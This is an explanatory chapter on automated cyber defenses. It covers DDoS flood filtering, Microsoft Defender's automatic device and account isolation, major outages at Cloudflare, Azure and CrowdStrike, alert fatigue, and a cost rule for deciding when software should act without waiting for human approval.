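Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2026, three times as many as a year earlier. Of these, 96% ended within 10 minutes and 98% stayed under 1 Gbps, though even 1 Gbps can overwhelm a single server. Only 251 exceeded 1 terabit per second (Tbps, or 1,000 Gbps). Attacks arrived at an average of 8,226 an hour.

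The largest floods can also be very short. Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report* gives a record of 31.4 Tbps, 262 times the peak of the Spamhaus attack. According to The Hacker News (2026), the flood came from a botnet known as Aisuru/Kimwolf in November 2025 and lasted 35 seconds. If it had stayed at its peak throughout, it would have delivered 137 terabytes. An analyst might have had time to do little more than open the alert, while a filter that took three seconds to start would have covered the remaining 32.

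Some attacks last long enough for an engineer to adjust a filter by hand. The longest from one family of botnets in that quarter lasted 49.7 hours. But even if people handled only the 4% of attacks that lasted 10 minutes or more, they would face 728,000 in the quarter, or about 330 an hour. Attacks on this scale are time-critical and saturating, like those in the Pentagon's local-defense rule, though they hit many thousands of targets instead of one ship.

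All of these figures come from Cloudflare, which sells the automatic defense they support. Cloudflare reported that 89% of network-layer attacks in the third quarter of 2025 ended within 10 minutes, which it said was too fast for "any human or on-demand service". Some of its competitors sell on-demand scrubbing. The attacks may also be short partly because of the defense, since attackers have little reason to continue a flood that has no effect.

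Hiesgen and colleagues examined 24 reports from 22 vendors, most of them about 2022. Even the most detailed did not clearly explain how the company identified an attack, and some featured numbers that made the threat look larger. Five reports described growth in direct-path attacks and none described a decline. For reflection attacks, two described growth and three described a decline. Hiesgen and colleagues also compared ten data sets from companies and universities over four years and found more differences than similarities. The number of attacks depends heavily on what a company counts as one attack, since a flood against 1,000 neighboring addresses could be recorded as one attack or 1,000. Averages can also mislead. Nawrocki and colleagues cited an industry figure of 218 minutes for the average attack duration at the end of 2018, which a small number of very long attacks could produce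 even if most were brief.

Trends in the largest attacks are also hard to explain. SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare says 1 Tbps DDoS attacks grew sixfold in the second quarter* (2026) reports 219 attacks above 1 Tbps in the last quarter of 2025, 130 in the first quarter of 2026 and 805 in the second. Cloudflare suggests that the fall to 251 in the third quarter may reflect police action against four botnets early in the year. The timing fits poorly, because the number rose sixfold in the second quarter before it fell.

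Cloudflare filters only what reaches its own network, because the law generally forbids companies from breaking into the attacking machines and disabling them. It passes the addresses of those machines to more than 800 other networks, whose operators can disconnect the machines.

### The base rate turned around

In the earlier antivirus example, where 1 file in 10,000 was malicious, a false-positive rate of 0.1% brought precision down to 9%. During a flood, the proportions are reversed. Suppose a website normally receives 1,000 packets a second and an attacker adds 999,000, so that 99.9% of the packets are hostile. With the same detection rate of 99% and the same false-positive rate of 0.1%, a filter drops

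0.99 × 999,000 = 989,010 hostile packets a second

0.001 × 1,000 = 1 harmless packet a second

The filter's precision is 989,010 / 989,011, or about 99.9999%. It is no more accurate than the scanner, but its precision is high because there are very few harmless packets for it to block by mistake.

The harm from false positives also has to be compared with what happens without a filter. If the website's connection can carry 100,000 packets a second, the unfiltered traffic is ten times what it can handle, and about 90% of all packets are lost, including harmless ones. The table is for the case where a company with enough capacity to receive the whole flood filters the traffic before it reaches this connection.

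| Defense | Hostile packets stopped | False-positive rate | Harmless packets lost, of 1,000 a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | about 900 |
| Blackholing that every network honors | 100% | 100% | 1,000 |
| Careful filter | 99% | 0.1% | 1 |
| Crude filter | 99% | 5% | 50 |
| Careful filter that misses more | 80% | 0.1% | about 500 |

A crude filter that drops 5% of legitimate packets would slow the site noticeably, but visitors would still be far better off than with no filter. Missed attacks also do more harm here than in the antivirus example, where a scanner that missed 30% of the malware lost little precision. In the last row, a filter that misses 20% of the flood lets through nearly 200,000 hostile packets a second, twice what the connection can carry, and about half of the legitimate traffic is lost. Vendors therefore have good reason to tune a filter to miss little once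 a flood has begun, even if it blocks somewhat more legitimate traffic.

The calculation applies only during a flood. A program first has to decide whether there is a flood, and the base rate is low. Suppose a provider checks a million addresses once a minute, or 1.44 billion checks a day. Cloudflare's figure of 197,400 attacks a day would make the base rate about 1 in 7,300, if each attack counts as one check. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the provider would raise 1.4 million false alarms a day, and only 12% of its alarms would be real. A false-positive rate of one in a million would reduce the false alarms to about 1,440 a day, and 99% of alarms would be real.

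Providers can reach such low rates partly because they can ignore small anomalies. Majkowski wrote that Cloudflare's servers absorbed minor floods and that the company intervened only when an attack exceeded a set size. Few harmless events are that large. Antivirus vendors cannot ignore small anomalies, because one malicious file can do all its damage by itself.

### Legitimate traffic taken for an attack

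The harmless events that cross the threshold are mostly sudden surges of visitors, such as when concert tickets go on sale or a news story brings readers to a small site. Real visitors can also behave like attackers. Nawrocki and colleagues note that clients send more SYN packets when an overloaded server does not answer, so legitimate traffic changes its pattern just when a filter has to identify it.

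Cloudflare made a mistake of this kind on May 31, 2018, with its own public DNS resolver, 1.1.1.1, which looks up the addresses of websites for users. Gatebot had worked from a hand-written list of Cloudflare's networks that included an exception for the resolver. Engineers replaced the list with a newer data source and left the exception out, so Gatebot classed the resolver's ordinary traffic as an attack and blocked it worldwide. *Today we mitigated 1.1.1.1* (Majkowski, 2018) gives the length of the outage as 17 minutes, although the clock times it lists are 15 minutes apart. Majkowski blamed insufficient testing and promised that Cloudflare would next block the resolver's traffic only during a real attack.

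A company soon notices if its whole service becomes unreachable, but smaller errors are harder to detect because a wrongly blocked visitor sees an error page and may go elsewhere without telling anyone. No major vendor appears to publish a false-positive rate for its DDoS mitigation. Cloudflare's report on 18.2 million attacks does not estimate how many were harmless surges, and its documentation explains how to handle false positives but not how often they occur. Laboratories test antivirus products for false positives by scanning millions of harmless files. A comparable test for DDoS mitigation would need recordings of real customers' traffic, including unusual surges, and independent judges to decide which of them were attacks.

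### Azure, July 30, 2024

Automatic defenses can also do damage after correctly recognizing an attack. On July 30, 2024, customers of Microsoft's Azure cloud service had trouble connecting between 11:45 and 19:43 UTC. Microsoft first said that a DDoS attack had activated its protection mechanisms, but that an error in their implementation "amplified the impact of the attack rather than mitigating it" (The Stack, 2024). The disruption affected water utilities, courts and banks, among other organizations (SecurityWeek, citing the BBC).

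According to an unofficial copy of Microsoft's *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the team responsible for Azure's web portal noticed a problem at 11:47. Network monitoring linked it to a site in Europe at 12:10. Engineers confirmed congestion there and started to reroute traffic at 12:55, 68 minutes after the portal team noticed the problem.

Microsoft's review found that the defenses had dealt with the flood with little effect on customers, and that the congestion began when they tried to return traffic to its normal route. One European site could not carry out the change, and a separate configuration error then drew traffic from other continents to the same site. Azure's customers first noticed problems more than an hour after the attack had ended. Most recovered at about 14:00, after engineers had corrected the routes.

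Cloudflare had a smaller failure of this type in June 2024, when a new mitigation mechanism exposed an old bug in its rate-limiting system. At the peak, Cloudflare returned an error page for 1.4% to 2.1% of web requests.

### Cloudflare, November 18, 2025

Cloudflare's worst outage since 2019 did not involve an attack. The company scores every web request by how likely it is that a program sent it, and customers can block requests based on the score. The machine-learning model that produces the scores reads a file listing the features, or traits of a request, that it uses. Cloudflare generates a new version of the file every few minutes and sends it to its whole network, because attackers change tactics quickly.

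On November 18, 2025, Cloudflare engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the feature file for the company's bot-detection system began to return duplicate rows. The file more than doubled in size (Cloudflare, 2025). The proxy software normally used about 60 features and had room for 200, so it crashed when it received a file with more, and visitors to many websites saw an error page. Servers with an older version of the proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked it as automated, so customers who blocked low scores turned away many real visitors.

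Some engineers wrongly suspected another flood from the Aisuru botnet. At first only part of the database produced bad files, so the network failed, recovered and failed again every few minutes, which is unusual for an internal fault. Cloudflare's status page, which other companies host, happened to go down at the same time. The first errors appeared at about 11:20 UTC, and engineers stopped the production of new files at 14:24. By 14:30 they had an older file in place and most traffic was flowing again. All services had recovered by 17:06.

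Cloudflare promised to check its own configuration files as strictly as files from outside, and to add more switches to turn off a feature everywhere at once. If the proxy had kept using the last working file, visitors would probably have noticed nothing. When Gmail's spam checks failed in January 2026, Google delivered the mail unchecked with a warning, but Cloudflare's newer proxy had no such fallback.

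More than 20% of the web uses Cloudflare's network, and the company's ability to absorb a flood of 31.4 Tbps depends on that scale. Hiesgen and colleagues observe that the concentration of websites on a few very large networks has protected the sites against floods and strengthened the networks' hold on the market. This concentration also allowed one oversized file to take down sites that were not under attack.

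## Automatic isolation of machines and accounts

An intruder who signs in with a stolen password doesn't flood the network with packets and may not use a malicious file, so security vendors sell software that looks for intruders by their behavior on the network. By 2021, the software from Microsoft, the market leader, acted without an analyst's approval by default. The most severe actions cut a computer off from the network or disable a user account. Isolating a computer or account by mistake can stop someone's work altogether, while quarantining a file by mistake only takes away that file.

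### Behavior instead of files

An endpoint is a device such as a laptop or a server. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) software installs a program called a sensor on each endpoint. The sensor records which programs start, which accounts sign in and which addresses the computer contacts, and sends these records to the vendor's servers. Some products also collect records from email and login systems, and vendors call these products extended detection and response (XDR).

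A file scanner is of little use against an intruder who uses only programs that belong to Windows, a technique known as living off the land. One such program, mshta.exe, runs small applications written like web pages. Quarantining it would repeat McAfee's mistake with svchost.exe. EDR software can instead raise an alert when mshta.exe fetches code from an unknown address, and another when that code changes Windows settings so that it will start again later. Because either event can also happen in harmless work, the software correlates alerts, joining those that share a computer, an account or an address into one incident and evaluating the incident as a whole.

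The reason for correlating is the base rate. Prinos and Brush (2026), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, a paper from the security company Horizon3.ai, cite a four-year study of the teams that watch corporate networks for attacks. Those teams received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day, and only 0.01% of the alerts belonged to real attacks. Suppose a vendor wants to act on such alerts automatically with a precision of 99%, and its software recognizes 99% of the real ones. Solving the precision formula for the false-positive rate gives

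*f* = (0.0001 × 0.99 × 0.01) / (0.9999 × 0.99) ≈ 0.000001

so the software may act on only one harmless alert in a million. Two signals that are each wrong one time in a thousand would reach that rate together if they were independent. They often are not, because an administrator who repairs a server remotely uses many of the same tools as an intruder and can set off the same alerts.

Microsoft describes four actions that its Defender products can take. Active Directory, in the third row, is the Windows service that stores an organization's accounts and checks their passwords.

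| Action | What it blocks | What keeps working |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate device | Nearly all of the computer's network traffic | Its connection to Defender |
| Contain device | Traffic between the suspicious device and protected computers | Traffic to other machines |
| Disable user | Every login with the account, in Active Directory or its cloud equivalent | Nothing that needs the account |
| Contain user | The account's logins and file access on protected computers | The account itself, in other places |

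### From approval to automation

At first, analysts isolated computers by hand, after reading the alerts and concluding that an intruder was using the machine. Microsoft has offered manual isolation since the Windows 10 Creators Update of 2017, according to iTnews' *Microsoft trials automatic device isolation from network in Defender for Endpoint*.

Microsoft also built an automated investigation that started whenever Defender raised an alert. It examined the files, processes and services on the affected computer, classed each as malicious, suspicious or clean, and prepared a remedy for whatever was malicious. At first the default setting was "Semi", under which a person had to approve every remedy. "Full" carried them out at once. *Microsoft Defender for Endpoint* (israelcohen, 2021), a post on the company's product blog, announced that customers who had signed up for preview features would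 move to "Full" on February 16, 2021. New customers already had it.

According to the post, Microsoft had become better at detecting malware and had added a way to undo remedies. The only figure given was that organizations with full automation had 40% more high-confidence malware samples removed than those with lower levels of automation. That supports the claim that malware stays in place while a remedy waits for approval. But organizations had chosen their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, and the post gave no false-positive rate for either.

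These remedies dealt with files and processes, but "attack disruption", which Microsoft introduced in late 2022, acts against the computers and accounts that an intruder is using. Microsoft first offered it to customers who had bought several Defender products, then extended it to those with Defender for Endpoint alone. *Microsoft Defender Brings Automated Attack Disruption to Endpoints* (Security Boulevard, 2023) reports that the extension was "on by default" and notes that smaller businesses often lack security tools and expertise. If each incident required approval, such a company might have no one to give it.

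Larger organizations have a similar gap at night. Microsoft describes an attack on a medical research lab that began at about 4 a.m. on a Friday in August 2023. The intruders connected to a database server and started to collect passwords, which they would have needed to reach 55 other devices. Defender contained the account they were using before they reached those devices.

Microsoft has since announced in *Automated investigation and response (AIR) integrated into antivirus with manual triggering removed* (2026) that from September 2026 administrators could no longer start an automated investigation by hand or view it as a separate process. Detection and response now run inside the always-on antivirus program. Five years earlier, the procedure had waited for a person's approval.

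### QNET and the 128 seconds

In May 2026 Microsoft added automatic device isolation to attack disruption, as a preview. Until then, attack disruption had mostly acted on accounts, which is not enough when malicious code already runs on the computer. Microsoft illustrates the new action with an incident at QNET, a direct-selling company with a small security team. A user opened a malicious file, which made mshta.exe fetch further code from the attacker's server. Microsoft gives these times, in UTC:

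| Time | Event | Seconds since first alert |
|---|---|---|
| 09:23:20 | The fetched code runs, and two detection engines raise alerts | 0 |
| 09:25:02 | Defender has correlated the alerts and selects isolation | 102 |
| 09:25:16 | The isolation procedure starts | 116 |
| 09:25:28 | The computer is off the network | 128 |

Defender spent four fifths of this time on the decision and 12 seconds on the isolation. The alert came mid-morning by the clock Microsoft used, so an attentive analyst might not have been much slower. But few teams can promise to watch every alert that closely, and QNET relies on Defender for the first five minutes of a serious incident.

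The 128 seconds also leave out anything that happened before the first alert. Microsoft's timeline places the opening of the file between 08:30 and 09:22, while its technical summary puts the start of mshta.exe at about 09:23:20. The attacker may therefore have had anywhere from seconds to most of an hour on the machine. After the isolation, Microsoft saw no more malicious activity and no attempt to reach other computers, but it cannot know how far the attacker would have got otherwise.

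Defender recorded each step of the isolation in an audit log. It would have lifted the isolation automatically after a set time, and QNET's staff could have released the computer earlier. The isolated computer stayed connected to Defender, so analysts could examine it remotely. Keeping a computer running also preserves the contents of its memory, which were lost when people used to unplug suspicious computers, as the consultant Robert Enderle pointed out in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026).

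The preview covers only workstations that Defender manages, not servers. According to IT-Administrator's *Preview*, customers can exempt devices completely, or list programs and network addresses that stay reachable during isolation. If a computer fails to respond to a release, an administrator can download a script that forces the release. The script works only on that computer and expires after three days. iTnews reports that Defender notifies Windows users when it has isolated their machine, but not Mac or Linux users.

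### An intruder with more accounts

QNET's attacker had one computer and had not yet moved to a second. Isolation is much harder when the intruder has several accounts, as in a ransomware attack on a large educational institution that Microsoft described in March 2026. Ransomware encrypts an organization's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key. Defender protected more than 2,000 of the institution's devices. The attacker worked from an unprotected computer and already had the password to a domain administrator account, which controls all the other accounts in Active Directory.

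On the first day the attacker mapped the network, and Defender raised alerts. On the second day they obtained passwords for several more privileged accounts and began moving between machines. Defender then acted against five accounts and blocked thousands of logins and access attempts, which slowed the attack considerably.

On the fifth day the attacker returned with other privileged accounts that Defender had not blocked and used Group Policy, which lets Windows administrators change settings on many computers at once. The first malicious policy was meant to turn off Defender's protection. Defender temporarily stopped new policies from reaching devices, which kept the change off about 85% of them. Ten minutes later the attacker sent out ransomware through Group Policy, but no machine was encrypted that way. Ransomware sent over ordinary file sharing did encrypt some computers before Defender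 blocked more than a dozen further accounts and devices. Microsoft says about 97% of targeted devices escaped encryption.

The outcome was good for the institution, but Defender's first action had left the intruder with working accounts for three days. Microsoft does not say what the institution's staff did in that time, though three days is ample time for a person to reset every privileged password. Automatic isolation is most valuable in the final minutes of such an attack, when, by Microsoft's estimate, thousands of devices can be encrypted in under five minutes. In the days before, an analyst who traces all the stolen accounts may achieve more than software that blocks only the ones it has recognized.

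Blocking all policy changes also stops legitimate administrators from making them. Microsoft acknowledges that organizations cannot leave such a restriction in place permanently, so Defender applied it only after detecting the tampering.

### What 99% would mean

Microsoft has given several figures for the reliability of these actions. In the QNET case, the threshold for isolating a device was "99% precision". Microsoft announced at its Ignite conference that Defender detects and disrupts attacks with "over 99% confidence", while an older product page said Defender acted only when its confidence in the presence of an attack was "above 99.99%". The Ignite announcement also said that Defender had disabled nearly half a million accounts in recent months. If 1% of those actions were mistaken, nearly 5,000 accounts would have been wrongly disabled, compared with nearly 50 at an error rate of 0.01%.

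| Microsoft's claim | What it describes | Mistakes per 1,000 actions | Mistakes per 500,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| "99% precision" | The verdict behind a device isolation | up to 10 | up to 5,000 |
| "over 99% confidence" | Detecting and disrupting an attack | fewer than 10 | fewer than 5,000 |
| "above 99.99% confidence" | The presence of an attack | fewer than 0.1 | fewer than 50 |

The calculation treats each percentage as precision. Microsoft's documentation supports this for the first two. It defines confidence as a detector's precision, measured on real customer data, and Microsoft promises 99% or higher for containment actions. The third percentage may instead be the certainty that an attack is under way. Defender could detect an attack with 99.99% certainty and still isolate the wrong person's laptop, so that figure could be compatible with 99% precision for the action.

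Any one customer would find it hard to notice mistakes at these rates. Even if 99% of isolations were correct, a company that sees ten a year would have about a 90% chance of no mistakes that year. Across all customers, a 1% error rate could still leave thousands of employees suddenly unable to sign in.

Only Microsoft can count these errors, and it has not published the count, the false-positive rate, the share of attacks that Defender misses, or how long a wrongly blocked person waits for release. For the 99% figure, Microsoft sorts correct detections from false ones by combining machine-learning results, correlation across its products and expert review. The first two resemble the evidence that led Defender to act, so if Defender mistakes a harmless pattern for an attack, part of the check may make the same mistake.

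According to Microsoft's older product page, the likelihood that ransomware would encrypt a Defender customer's data had fallen "by 300%" over 18 months, but no likelihood can fall by more than 100%. The page also describes a multinational company that attackers hit in early 2024. In the second wave, Defender protected more than 99% of the devices it covered, while the attackers encrypted all of the roughly 1,000 servers that ran another vendor's product. This is the closest thing to a comparison in Microsoft's material, but it compares user devices with servers. Microsoft chose the case and did not name the other vendor or describe how the customer had set up that vendor's product.

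### A test outside Microsoft

Prinos and Brush ran Defender in a small laboratory network of eight computers and left automatic response at its default, full automation. They attacked the network with NodeZero, a simulated-intrusion program that their employer sells. They mainly wanted to find out how to test language models that choose Defender's settings, but the records of 20 simulated intrusions also contain a good deal about the automatic responses.

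On May 18, 2026, Defender blocked 111 actions by accounts it had contained. Two days later, with the same network and settings, it blocked 991. It also blocked kinds of connection that had not appeared in the earlier records. Alerts left over from earlier runs may have been part of the cause, because they raised Defender's estimate of the risk on each computer. After Prinos and Brush began clearing these alerts between experiments, the baseline counts fell to 2 and 71. In some early runs, Defender had stopped NodeZero so thoroughly that the tests produced almost no data.

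Customers would find it difficult to predict changes in how Defender reaches its decisions, because Microsoft can make them without a visible update, and administrators can see Defender's actions but not how the classifier chose them. By contrast, the operators of a Phalanx gun know that its rules stay the same from day to day.

In nearly every run, Defender also contained only one account, the one through which NodeZero had entered. NodeZero went on using several others, including administrator accounts, which Defender did not contain. The attacker at the educational institution benefited from the same gap. Prinos and Brush cite an earlier test of eleven EDR products, in which most neither blocked nor logged the majority of attacks.

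They also examined a fixed rule against password theft, from the same family as the rule that deleted shortcuts in 2023. It fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal passwords. The harmless program svchost.exe set it off 38 of the 55 times. Defender logs repeated events of this kind only once an hour, so the rule may have stopped more attempts than the log shows.

The test can't be used to estimate the missing error rate for isolations, because nobody worked in the laboratory and Defender had no employees to mistake for intruders. Measuring that rate properly would require records of ordinary work at many organizations and an independent judgment of each isolation. Microsoft has this kind of data, but outside researchers do not.

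### The SANS experiment

Apart from errors, isolation could also harm the organization it protects if an attacker turned it against its owner. In *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a student paper published in May 2026 by the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, Enriquez (2026) examined whether an attacker could do this. He built a test network with 18 user accounts, partly on local servers and partly in Microsoft's cloud. He then simulated an intruder at a keyboard, using several accounts, until Defender was confident enough to act.

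Defender disabled all 18 accounts. One belonged to the domain administrator, and without it nobody could manage the domain, CSO Online reports. Defender's own response had produced the outcome a saboteur would have wanted. The result resembles the allergy attacks on automatic worm signatures, in which an attacker tricked a filter into blocking legitimate visitors.

Defender may have made no mistake by Microsoft's measure. Each account did show hostile behavior, so all 18 actions could count as correct, and a precision of 99% or even 100% would not reflect the problem. Defender lacked a limit on the total number of actions. A person who had to approve the eighteenth would probably have noticed that no accounts would be left. Enriquez recommends system-wide limits of this kind, along with special protection for privileged accounts.

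The experiment used one network with very few accounts, all controlled by the person running the test. In an organization with thousands of employees, an attacker would first need access to many more accounts to have the same effect, and could do other damage with that access. An attacker would more plausibly use the trick to lock out a few administrators during an attack. Johannes Ullrich, dean of research at SANS, warned CSO Online of that risk in organizations that leave such features unconfigured.

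Confusion over automatic responses can do harm even when no attacker causes it. Enriquez also described a real incident from the spring of 2025, in which an employee typed a password into a phishing site. Within minutes, Defender disabled the account, forced a new password and restricted logins on a number of devices. The analysts did not realize that the restrictions came from Defender, so they took them for signs that the intruder was spreading and called in the security leadership. In a milder case, an administrator who posts on Microsoft's forum as redherring was looking through the settings for the feature that had disabled an account when another user identified it as attack disruption.

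Microsoft did not comment on the paper, but it told CSO Online that customers should keep attack disruption on because an intruder can do significant damage given a few more minutes. It also said administrators can set the level of automation for each group of devices, exempt particular users, devices and addresses, and reverse any action.

Exempting a few administrator accounts would have prevented the complete lockout in Enriquez's network. But Microsoft generally advises against exemptions in its documentation because they weaken the protection. The attack on the educational institution illustrates the risk, since the intruder used privileged accounts. A reasonable compromise is to exempt one or two emergency accounts that nobody uses in daily work, keep their passwords offline, and alert a person to any login.

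Undoing an automatic response can take longer than the response itself. Prinos and Brush could clear alerts and release isolated computers with a program, but they had to release contained users by hand in Defender's web portal. This is easy for one account but would take hours after a mistake that affected several hundred.

### CrowdStrike, July 19, 2024

The sensor itself can also fail. The largest failure of EDR software so far came from a faulty update, not from a judgment about an intruder. At 04:09 UTC on July 19, 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike sent a small configuration file to Windows computers running Falcon, its competitor to Defender. The file was meant to help Falcon recognize a technique that attackers had been using, but computers that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines were affected,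 less than 1% of all Windows computers. Airlines canceled thousands of flights, and hospitals, banks and broadcasters lost systems.

CrowdStrike explained the cause in a technical analysis the following month. The new file used a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. Earlier rules of that type had accepted anything in the last field, so the sensor had never needed the missing value. The new rule did need it, which led the sensor to read memory it should not have touched. Because the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike's checking program should have rejected the file but had a bug of its own.

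The failure was more like Cloudflare's outage of November 2025, which involved an oversized file, than a false positive, because Falcon had not mistaken anything harmless for an attack. The repair resembled McAfee's in 2010. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but computers that could not start could not receive the correction. Somebody had to start many of them in a repair mode and delete the file, often after finding the key to an encrypted disk. Nearly all the sensors were working again after about ten days.

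Many customers thought they had guarded against this, because Falcon let them keep the sensor software one or two versions behind the latest so that others would encounter new faults first. That setting did not cover the configuration files, which CrowdStrike sent to every sensor at once to respond quickly to new attacks.

A staged release would have limited the damage, because the fault appeared almost immediately. If CrowdStrike had first sent the file to 1% of its customers' computers and waited, it would have affected about 85,000 machines instead of 8.5 million. With 0.1%, it would have affected about 8,500. If the first 1% had been entire organizations, a few hospitals would have lost all their computers, whereas with a random 1%, a hospital with 5,000 computers would have lost about 50.

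The wait between rollout stages also has to be longer than the time it takes to notice a fault, and the few minutes between Google's stages in 2009 were too short. Vendors also have to check for computers that stop reporting, because a crashed computer sends no error report. CrowdStrike afterwards began releasing these files in stages and let customers choose when to receive them. Microsoft validates new attack-disruption detectors in audit mode and then releases them gradually. Microsoft's *Ignite 2026* (2026) lists customer control over the rollout of security changes as a new feature.

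A wrong isolation is much harder to catch this way than a crash. Suppose a new detector isolates the wrong computer 5% of the time instead of the promised 1%, and its first stage leads to 20 isolations. The chance that none of the 20 is a mistake is

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so more than a third of the time the faulty detector would look perfect and go on to the next stage. A detector that kept its promise would show no mistakes in 82% of cases. To tell the two apart reliably, the vendor would need several hundred isolations and someone to investigate each of them.

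## Why automation was accepted in these uses and refused in others

Microsoft now disables accounts automatically by default, but many security teams turn such features off. Hardly any organization lets software break into an attacker's computer or install unsupervised updates on a power station's controllers. The table compares the accepted uses with these two refused ones.

| Use | Time to act | Volume | Base rate | Cost of a wrong action | Undoing it | Whose property | Errors noticed |
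|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point defense | Seconds | A few targets, rarely | High when crews switch it on | Deaths | Impossible | The incoming missile | At once |
| Flood filtering | Seconds to minutes | Thousands of attacks an hour | Very high during a flood, low otherwise | Lost visitors | Remove the filter | Traffic to the customer | At once if a service fails, otherwise slowly |
| Antivirus quarantine | Before the file opens | Millions of files | Very low | One program, or a dead computer | Easy if the computer starts | The customer's files | Hours for common files, perhaps never for rare ones |
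| Email filtering | Seconds to minutes | Thousands of messages a second | High | A late or lost message | Easy from the junk folder | The recipient's mail | Days, or never |
| Isolation | Minutes to days | Few actions per company | About 1 alert in 10,000 | One employee or a whole company locked out | Minutes to hours | The company's computers and accounts | Minutes |
| Striking back | Rarely urgent | Few | Uncertain, since attackers use other people's machines | Damage to a stranger, or a conflict between states | Often impossible | Somebody else's | Perhaps never |
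| Unattended industrial patching | Days to months | Few | Low on any given day | Stopped production or injuries | May need a shutdown | The operator's plant | Often only when something fails |

No single column separates the accepted uses from the refused ones, so the columns have to be weighed together. Automation was accepted for email filtering even though filtering is not urgent, and for the Phalanx gun even though nobody can undo its shots. Industrial operators decline automatic patching even though they own the machines.

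### A rule for acting without waiting

Suppose a detector raises an alarm, and the software can either act at once or wait for a person. Let *p* be the chance that the alarm is true, *L* the damage the attack does while the person decides, and *C* the cost of a wrong action. Acting at once does harm only if the alarm is false, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *C*. Waiting does harm only if the alarm is true, which gives an expected cost of *p* × *L*. The software should therefore act without waiting when

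*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

which is the same as

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

For a given type of alarm, *p* is the precision. *L* covers only the damage done during the wait. A half-hour wait does little damage if an intruder will spend the next week quietly mapping a company's network, even if he may later ruin the company.

Graham treated losing a legitimate message as ten times as bad as receiving a spam, which makes *C* 10 and *L* 1. A filter should then divert a message only if the chance that it is spam exceeds 10/11, or 91%, close to the 0.9 his program used. Phishing does more harm in the inbox than ordinary spam. If a phishing message does, on average, five times as much harm as losing a legitimate message, the threshold falls to 1/6, or 17%.

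Suppose an online shop earns $100 a minute, and its software can drop packets immediately while an engineer needs 15 minutes to write a filter. If a flood keeps out 90% of visitors, waiting for the engineer costs 15 × $100 × 0.9 = $1,350. If the software mistakes ordinary traffic for a flood and its crude filter drops 5% of real visitors for the same 15 minutes, the mistake costs $75. The software should therefore act if the chance of a real flood is above about 5%. During a sale that brings in ten times the usual income, both costs rise tenfold, so the threshold stays the same.

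Suppose an administrator's account behaves suspiciously. Ransomware would cost the company $2 million, and there is a 5% chance that the intruder launches it in the 30 minutes an analyst needs to respond, so the expected loss from waiting, *L*, is $100,000. Wrongly disabling the account might cost $10,000 in lost work if the company has several administrators. If nobody else can manage the network, it might stop the business for a day and cost $400,000. At night, with no analyst until morning, the chance of ransomware during the wait might be 50%.

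| Action | *C* | *L* | Act at once if *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a message in the junk folder | 10 | 1 | 91% |
| Filter a flood, ordinary day | $75 | $1,350 | 5% |
| Filter a flood, during a sale | $750 | $13,500 | 5% |
| Disable one of several administrators | $10,000 | $100,000 | 9% |
| Disable the only administrator, by day | $400,000 | $100,000 | 80% |
| Disable the only administrator, at night | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | 29% |

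The dollar figures are invented, but the thresholds differ so much that no general standard of accuracy could suit all six cases. For the administrator accounts, most of the difference comes from *C*, which a company can lower by keeping a spare account.

The rule has three weaknesses. It treats each alarm separately, but one bad update can cause thousands of wrong actions at once. A support team that can repair one computer in half an hour cannot repair 10,000 in a day. The rule also takes *p* as given, although an attacker may be able to fake the evidence, as in the allergy attacks on worm filters. Finally, it adds up the harm regardless of who suffers it. An internet provider that blackholes a customer's address protects its other customers, but the customer under attack loses every visitor with or without the blackhole.

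### How well people check alarms

The calculation so far is based on the assumption that people always decide correctly when asked. Most of the evidence about this comes from security operations centers, the teams that watch an organization's network for attacks. Alert fatigue is the usual term for what happens when these teams receive more alarms than they can examine carefully.

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) describes the 2013 break-in at the American retailer Target, which had recently bought a $1.6 million detection system from the security company FireEye. The system detected the attackers' malware and raised an alarm, which Target's security team in Bangalore passed on to the one in Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. The attackers then stole millions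 of customers' card details.

Alahmadi and colleagues regard Target's setting as normal. Most security teams avoid automatic actions that could disrupt the business, because they have seen so many false alarms. Of 20 practitioners surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 18 agreed that a human must take part in detection and first analysis. The people who know the alarms best therefore want to keep human approval for each incident, but under the conditions they describe, that approval can't be very careful.

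According to *Cutting the Fuse*, a typical large company receives over 17,000 alerts a week, more than half of them false. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) report in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* that a team usually has 2 to 10 people. If ten people spent 40 hours a week on nothing but alerts, they would have about 1.4 minutes for each. Some centers receive far more alerts. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, collected 115 million network alerts from a single center over four years, or about 79,000 a day.

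Analysts cope with alert fatigue by taking shortcuts. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that they use rules to suppress whole classes of alerts, skim by severity, and rely too much on the scores that tools assign. A team that suppresses a class of alerts has in effect automated its decision to ignore them, and such rules tend to outlive their purpose. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that exceptions written to silence false alarms accumulate in collections of detection rules and stay there.

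People also get worse at recognizing attacks when they rarely see them. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes an earlier experiment in which Varun Dutt and colleagues trained one group on alarms of which 52% were real and another on alarms of which 12% were. Both groups then judged alarms of which 32% were real. The first group caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms. *Cry Wolf* (2020) notes that more than 95% of intrusion alarms are often false in practice, which is a smaller share of real attacks than even the second group saw in training.

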